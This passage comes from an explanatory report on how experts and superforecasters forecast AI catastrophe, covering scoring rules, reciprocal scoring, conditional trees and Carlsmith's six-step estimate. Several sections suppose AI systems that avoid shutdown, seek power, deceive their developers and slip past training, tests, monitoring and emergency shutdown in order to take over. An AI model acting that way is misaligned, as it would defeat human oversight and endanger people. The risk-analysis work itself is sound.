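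The group went through about 250 ideas, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four of the most promising. Nobody found a question like Alice and Bob's. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. A yes would raise the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, the team calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

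The skeptics' low starting point limits how far anyone can expect them to move. A coherent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If her probability is 0.1% now, she can see at most a 10% chance that it will be 1% or higher in 2030, because a 10% chance of 1% is enough to bring the average to 0.1%. This limits only what she expects, so a run of alarming events could still change her mind. The team did not ask what people would think if several cruxes came true together.

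The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants largely wanted to see progress in preventing misalignment. If experts they trusted agreed on a solution in principle, their median forecast would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would not change. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI seizing power somewhere, for example by swinging an election on its own initiative. Several popular topics, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require safety tests, made no difference to the median member of either group.

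For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their own. The skeptics would not change their estimate in that case, but would raise it to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%.

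### Later dates and other disasters

Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

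Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population through misalignment, or push human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. But this question both extended the deadline and added milder outcomes, so the comparison does not show how much each change narrowed the gap, or whether the groups disagree only about timing.

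The groups were no closer on milder outcomes when the deadline stayed at 2100. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The skeptics' figure was about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the gap between the groups was wider in percentage points. The groups therefore disagree about more than whether a few people would survive on remote islands.

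### Why the two sides stayed apart

The 2023 project is fairly good evidence against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, which is that the two sides misunderstood each other. At the end, each side summarized the other's best arguments mostly in the terms the other side had used. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have achieved what 50 to 100 did not. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. This argument mirrors the skeptics' argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and a person's forecast depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default.

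The groups started from different defaults. The skeptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants began with the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. People with such different starting points can respond to the same evidence in the same way and still disagree. Suppose both sides learn something that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By the rules of probability, each should double its odds. A skeptic at 0.1% moves to 0.2% and a concerned participant at 25% moves to 40%, so the gap in percentage points grows. Moving the skeptic from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and arguments about an unprecedented event are rarely that strong.

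The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. One commenter on the summary replied that only people who expect more of the same can point to history, so those who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince a group of proven forecasters should count heavily against the argument for AI catastrophe. This point is weaker because superforecasters earned their reputation on a different kind of question, about events at most a couple of years away. On the tournament's 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, they did about as well as the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion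 Tournament*.

Karger and colleagues favor the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The first observation is weak evidence, because anyone who thinks the danger comes from much more capable future systems would sincerely forecast the same pattern. The second is harder to explain as sound reasoning, although people who mostly talk to others in AI safety might make that mistake innocently.

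Personality may also play a part. The skeptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody measured either trait. Group loyalty could explain why people would follow their own peers but not the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people trust their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind among them as a sign that they had learned something important.

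Karger has wondered whether agreement on probabilities was the right goal. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks. One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

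After many experts dropped out of the tournament, Karger came to prefer surveying people repeatedly to keeping them in an online debate for four months. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) takes this approach. It asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public questions in rounds, called waves, and collects their written reasons.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement among the experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the experts came to agree, about half of the variation would remain.

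In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the experts answered a question about the same kind of catastrophe as in the tournament, one in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median answers.

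| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single figure would hide this difference. In *Introducing LEAP*, which reports results from before the ninth wave, experts on average gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, leaving 49% for something in between. If the risk by 2100 in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 4% and 8%. This calculation is rough because it combines averages with medians and answers from different dates.

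Suppose a planner is told only that the risk is 6%. If AI progress then speeds up, she knows the figure is out of date but not by how much. With the conditional forecasts, she can raise her estimate toward 10%, or lower it toward 2% if progress stalls, without waiting for another survey. She can also prepare emergency measures and use them only if the rapid scenario begins.

The forecasters' written reasons suggest that speed itself accounts for part of the eight-point difference. But rapid progress may also come with fiercer competition between countries or less regulation, so slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by the full eight points. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

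Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI will cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%. The superforecasters' low probabilities of extinction in the earlier tournament therefore need not reflect a general belief that AI is safe.

### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about much nearer and smaller harms. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a well-known expert. The experts included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, according to MIT Sloan, and went through three rounds in late 2025.

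The experts judged how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause harm over the following five years, at each of five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10%.

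These percentages are far higher than LEAP's figures for 2030, but they refer to a much less severe event. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, whereas a catastrophe as LEAP defines it would kill more than 800 million people. The scale also equates $100 billion with a million lives, or $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not match and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. They describe 10% as a reference point for comparing risks and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it.

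The Delphi results are hard to reconcile with LEAP's even for smaller disasters. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, since an AI-designed virus could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability, so the total could be lower, but not lower than the 21.5% for the largest single risk. LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance, by 2031, of an event that killed at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. The two panels could agree only if nearly all the Delphi risks referred to the same few disasters, or if much of the probability was for harms such as democratic collapse, which LEAP's question left out. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can raise. And Saeri's team asked about 24 causes one at a time, which may have raised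 the answers, as naming loss of control seems to have done in Grace's survey.

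## Whether anyone's accuracy on such questions can be tested

When two weather forecasters disagree, people can check their records. If it rained on about 30 of the 100 days for which one of them said 30%, her next 30% forecast deserves some trust. Nobody can yet settle the disagreement between superforecasters and AI safety researchers this way, because the catastrophe has not happened and most of the forecasts' deadlines are decades away. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for a track record.

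### How scoring rules work

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a grade. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
- Logarithmic score = ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

A lower Brier score is better. Logarithmic scores are never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Her logarithmic scores would be −0.11 and −2.30. The rules differ most for a person who says 0% and is wrong. Her Brier score is 1, which later good forecasts can offset in her average, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity, so her average stays at minus infinity however well she forecasts afterward.

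Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 10% and reports it, her expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09, where lower is better. If she reports 20% instead, she expects 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.10, and reporting 0% also gives her 0.10.

Scoring rules meant to reward honest forecasts don't work for extinction because, as with a bet, nobody would be left to collect or pay. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of *p* can be affected by her score only if humanity survives. Her penalty is then *p*², so she does best by saying 0% whatever she believes. Even for catastrophes with survivors, a reward that comes decades later gives little incentive now. At 5% interest, a $1,000 prize paid in 2100 is worth about $27 today.

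Superforecasters' existing records don't cover such small risks either. The first superforecasters earned their reputations in a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions, mostly about world politics, for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. A forecaster could therefore do very well in the tournament without showing whether she can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

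### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that scoring forecasts cannot, in practice, detect systematic overestimation of very small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic rule, and a trillion on the Brier rule.

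The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. G's habit matters only for events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one question in a hundred. On those questions F's logarithmic score is better by 0.0025 on average, so his average lead over all questions is 0.000025. Luck moves each forecaster's score on a typical question by about 0.5, so a run of surprising outcomes for one of them far outweighs the lead. The figure of a hundred million is 1 divided by 0.01⁴, which gives the scale of the answer but leaves out constant factors. With those included, F would need about two billion forecasts.

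If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, because 99 times out of 100 they give identical answers and get identical scores. The typical variation in the gap between their scores falls to 0.005 per question. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, its expected lead must be about 1.645 times the typical variation in the total gap. That takes (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)², or about 108,000, questions.

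Most of those questions don't help distinguish F from G, since their answers differ on only 1% of them. An organizer who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² questions, or about 1,100. Both figures are too low, because F usually beats G by a little but occasionally loses by a lot. Correcting for this raises them to about 137,000 and 1,400. Under the Brier rule, the calculation without this correction gives about 81,000 and 810 instead of a trillion.

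Larger errors would show up after fewer questions. Suppose G says 1% for events that have a one-in-a-million chance. If his 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 such events happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a few hundred such events were tested and none happened, that would be good evidence that his estimates were too high. A similar test could distinguish between the tournament's two median figures for AI causing extinction by 2100. If a hundred independent dangers each had the experts' 3% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happened would be 95%. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would be 32%.

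But no one has a hundred independent dangers that resemble advanced AI. An organizer could ask forecasters about rare floods, plane crashes and coups to find out who is good at estimating small probabilities in general. Scoring their answers can't show whether that skill would carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this argument, which is better than their arithmetic. They say that an excellent record on elections would give us no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

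More or faster forecasters would not help, because there are too few outcomes to compare their forecasts with. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters on its test of short-run questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that works with superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from a single round in 2024. Whoever is right, AI could soon make a hundred thousand forecasts cheaply, but this would not provide the outcomes needed to test them.

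Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of small risks upward. The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is far too high, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper end of her range. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under a proper rule, she expects the best score if she reports the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one. That report is consistent with her beliefs rather than an exaggeration, since half a cent is also what she should pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. But the single figure doesn't show how unsure she is, which matters if readers take it for a measurement.

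### Paying people to predict each other

When there is no outcome to check forecasts against, an organizer can grade forecasters against other forecasters. In reciprocal scoring, the organizer divides people with strong records into two separate teams, and each person earns more the closer she comes to predicting the other team's median forecast. If she expects the other team to research the question honestly and well, her best prediction of their median is her own estimate of the truth.

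*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how the method could fail, using a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, only the third is stable. The method therefore depends on having conscientious people in the tournament and on everyone knowing they are there.

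A forecaster might also leave out something she knows if she doubts that the other team knows it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the teams anonymous.

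The researchers tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group was promised $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. A second group could win the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery that did not depend on accuracy.

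On the main measure, which compared each person's middle estimate with the outcome, the reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group. The median error was 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average in the reciprocal group, 0.53 below in the Brier group, and 0.34 below in the lottery group itself. On a second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group but better than the lottery group. The reciprocal and Brier groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

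This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a panel of experts as to match reality. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring of AI risk. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the participants were predicting a separate panel, not a team that was predicting them in return. The superforecasters on that panel won prizes based on what really happened, so the forecasts that participants tried to match were still tied to real outcomes. With a question about extinction by 2100, each team predicts the other, and neither is ever scored against the outcome.

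The second study by Karger and colleagues came closer to this situation. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The researchers told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. This removes the problem that governments tend to adopt strict policies when matters are already bad. The teams converged on similar recommendations, and Karger and colleagues think these hold up in hindsight. But the method rewards forecasters for converging, so their agreement can't by itself show that the answers were right.

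Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the method's defense needs two assumptions: that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth, and that the forecaster has no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt the first for AI catastrophe because they see little evidence for forecasters to find. The second became harder to defend once the 2022 tournament published its medians. In a repeat, a participant who wants to match other superforecasters could start from their 2022 median of 0.38% and adjust it a little for recent news. Estimates would then cluster more tightly each time, even if no one had learned anything about AI.

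This criticism applies less to the 2022 medians, because they come from people's own beliefs and not from the paid predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of existential risk. This would support the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts were also good at predicting the future of AI. But it may only mean that people with unusual views find it harder to guess what everyone else thinks.

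Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that it had incorrectly presented a question whose answer depended on the panelists' own later judgments. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to call progress rapid is not giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

### What the resolved questions showed

The 2022 tournament also included questions with early deadlines, partly to find out whether people who predict the near future accurately agree about the far future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

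The forecasters badly underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions were about the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (school and university subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
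|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster general progress in AI would have raised all four results at once, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent tests. The experts had thought that surprise two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the tests had been independent, the results would have favored the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios.

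The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Their better results there could come from knowledge of AI or from a general tendency among experts to expect a lot from their own field.

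Superforecasters and experts did about equally well over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts did better than a typical individual by about one standard deviation.

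Yet individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The first method's success is a reason to be cautious about any record built up in quiet years. For human extinction, assuming no change means forecasting 0%, which would score perfectly in every year that extinction didn't happen, even if the risk was high.

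The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about long-run risk. The measure of skill is noisy enough to hide a modest link, because it rests on so few questions and only some of them are about AI. Still, neither people who are worried about catastrophe nor people who aren't can use this result to claim that better forecasters agree with them.

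Other contests seemed to show the same underestimates, which might suggest a consistent bias that could be corrected for. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and superforecasters underestimated the scores the most. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

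After underestimating earlier progress, forecasters overestimated it on at least some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters asked at the end of 2024 or later overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Some predicted that the year's best score would be near 90%, arguing that scores usually climb quickly to near the maximum once they start to rise, but it was nearer 80%. A blogger at Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions in December 2024 that were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. Raising every forecast to correct for past underestimates would have made the test forecasts worse and the revenue forecasts better.

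These records have a more basic limit, because test scores bear mainly on when advanced AI will arrive, and the tournament's two sides disagreed much more about what it would do. A forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability that capable AI would kill people.

More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the most accurate members of its LEAP panel and see what they believe about other topics, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By 2030 researchers will at least be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years differ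 from people who forecast well over one or two.

### Questions that resolve sooner

The short-run questions would be more useful if their answers bore directly on catastrophe. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find such questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would make them much more worried. Assuming that event had happened, they named a second for a later date, such as 2050, and then a third. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the probability of extinction changes with the events along it.

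Most of the interviewees' ideas were too vague to score, so the researchers rewrote them as 75 questions with detailed rules. For example, one expert proposed the arrival of AI that can plan and understands its strategic position, as defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The researchers changed this to whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. The new question can be answered, but the answer depends on one person's opinion of AI rather than on a fact about it.

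The team ranked questions by their value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. Suppose she puts extinction at 4%, thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a specified smaller disaster by 2030, and would raise her extinction estimate to 12% if it did. To be coherent, she must lower the estimate to 2% if the disaster doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%. By Bayes' rule, she must also think that the smaller disaster would happen by 2030 in 60% of futures that end in extinction (0.2 × 12% / 4%) and in about 18% of the others.

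To measure a change from an old probability *p* to a new one *q*, the team used a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is how much she would expect her logarithmic score to improve if she switched from *p* to *q*, given that she now believes *q*. It is 0.055 for a rise from 4% to 12% and 0.0063 for a fall from 4% to 2%. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.2 × 0.055 + 0.8 × 0.0063, or about 0.016. If she could learn for certain whether extinction was coming, the value would be 0.168. The answer to the question about the smaller disaster would therefore remove about 10% of her uncertainty on average.

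A more dramatic event can be much less informative. If some event would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, asking about it would reduce her uncertainty by about 0.6%. She will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, which will barely change her estimate. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events.

Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, rated the questions. They first spent about a minute on each of the 75, and the team used these forecasts to help choose a shorter list for closer study. The team then compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those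 from the sites. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this advantage over the site questions could be due to chance.

The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems in some country would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of citizens from voting in a national election. If this happened, the superforecasters would raise their estimate of extinction about thirteenfold. The answers to popular questions, such as whether AI could make a film or play chess at a certain level, would hardly change it.

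The factor of nine should be interpreted cautiously. The team had screened most of its own questions for informativeness, partly with the same eight people, and then compared the best of them with questions chosen for their popularity. With eight raters, one person can also dominate an average, as McCaslin and colleagues say happened with the question about shutting people out. Both amounts are also small, since the interview questions for 2030 would on average settle just over 1% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with just over 0.1% for the popular ones.

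Nearly half of the topic labels that the team gave to AI questions on the forecasting sites were for AI's abilities or investment in it, and only 7% were for harm caused by AI. Among labels for the interview questions, 20% were for harm. Someone with an excellent record on the popular forecasting-site questions has therefore mostly shown that she can predict how capable AI will be.

As in the 2023 project, the two sides wanted different evidence. For eleven experts, who on average put the probability of extinction at about 17%, the most informative question was whether the world would still lack a general AI system that passes alignment tests by 2070. The answer would resolve almost 15% of their uncertainty, but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. A public list of early warning signs would therefore have to include some that one side considers irrelevant.

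Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Someone who gives a smaller disaster a 20% chance, and extinction a 12% chance if that disaster happens, must put the overall chance of extinction at 2.4% or more. Many of the superforecasters at first gave answers that broke this rule and were asked to try again. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if there was a warning disaster, but one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that such a disaster might frighten governments into action and so reduce the danger. Both could be true, because the disaster would be a sign that AI is more dangerous than people had thought and also a reason to do something about it. The interviewers did not ask people to separate the two effects.

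McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 onward whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Suppose AI shuts a country's citizens out of their bank accounts. A superforecaster who had said she would then multiply her estimate by 13, but left it unchanged, would owe an explanation. If she did multiply it by 13, she would be consistent, but the right factor might still have been 2 or 200.

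## Calculating a figure from separate steps, and combining many people's figures

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by listing the things that would have to happen first, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities together. Nobody can yet check the result against the outcome, but critics can see how she reached it and say which step they dispute. They couldn't do this if she gave only a final figure, such as 5%.

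### Six steps to a catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published a much-discussed calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses power, by 2070, to AI systems it cannot control. These systems would outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

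| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
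| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% steps lower the product most. On the first, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. But a company only needs one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and tests, lawsuits and fear of a backlash should discourage companies from using systems they doubt. On the second, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less damage than the defeat of humanity, and people might get the problem under control after damage on that scale.

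He told readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. One reviewer of the report kept the first and last figures, raised the middle four to 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%, and got 30%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. This estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to the six steps, so it doesn't show whether his view has changed since 2022.

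### Why the steps can't be judged separately

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is always correct, but a forecaster can misapply it by estimating the probability of a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have already happened.

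Suppose an AI system can take over only if four safeguards fail: its training, the tests before release, the monitoring during use and the emergency shutdown. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will be good at deceiving their developers. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if they are, and a 10% chance if they aren't. The overall chance that any one safeguard fails is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%.

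If she raises 34% to the fourth power, she gets 1.3%. The right answer is 0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.1⁴, or 19.7%, about fifteen times as high. If the first safeguard fails, AI systems are probably good at deception, which raises the chance that the second fails too from 34% to 74%. If all the earlier safeguards have failed, the chance of failure is 88% for the third and 90% for the fourth.

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the habit of getting low probabilities from long lists of steps. The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures,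 his chance of passing the last two should then have been at most 25%, but it was 75% on prediction markets.

This is good evidence that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low, but weaker evidence against his overall forecast. Replacing the last two stages with the markets' 75% raises the total only from 1.6% to 4.7%, because the probabilities for the first four stages already multiply to 6%. Those four might also have been too low, but one surprising nomination isn't enough to show that.

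### Arguments about the length of the chain

Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that people who want to sound reasonably unsure tend to give each step a probability near 50%, so a chain of *n* steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

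Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps: such systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, slightly lower than with six steps. If the number of steps alone were lowering his estimate, the three-step version should have given a higher figure. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence against this.

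Soares tried both versions himself and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to raise the later probabilities enough.

The three-step version shows where the two men disagree. Soares's answers were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give a total about 17 times Carlsmith's. His answer is 1.3 times Carlsmith's on whether the systems become feasible, 2.7 times on whether safety is the harder option, and 4.75 times on whether unsafe systems would then defeat humanity. A debate about when powerful AI will arrive would therefore address only a small part of their disagreement. They differ far more about whether people could recover from a failure. Soares expects few useful warnings because he thinks AI will pass quickly from being unable to do $1 trillion of damage to being able to kill everyone.

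A long chain can also make survival look unlikely. Soares imagines someone who thinks humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers are competent and careful about it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, describes a more extreme case, in which someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds cautious for a year like 2093. Over the whole century, that implies a 63% chance of extinction.

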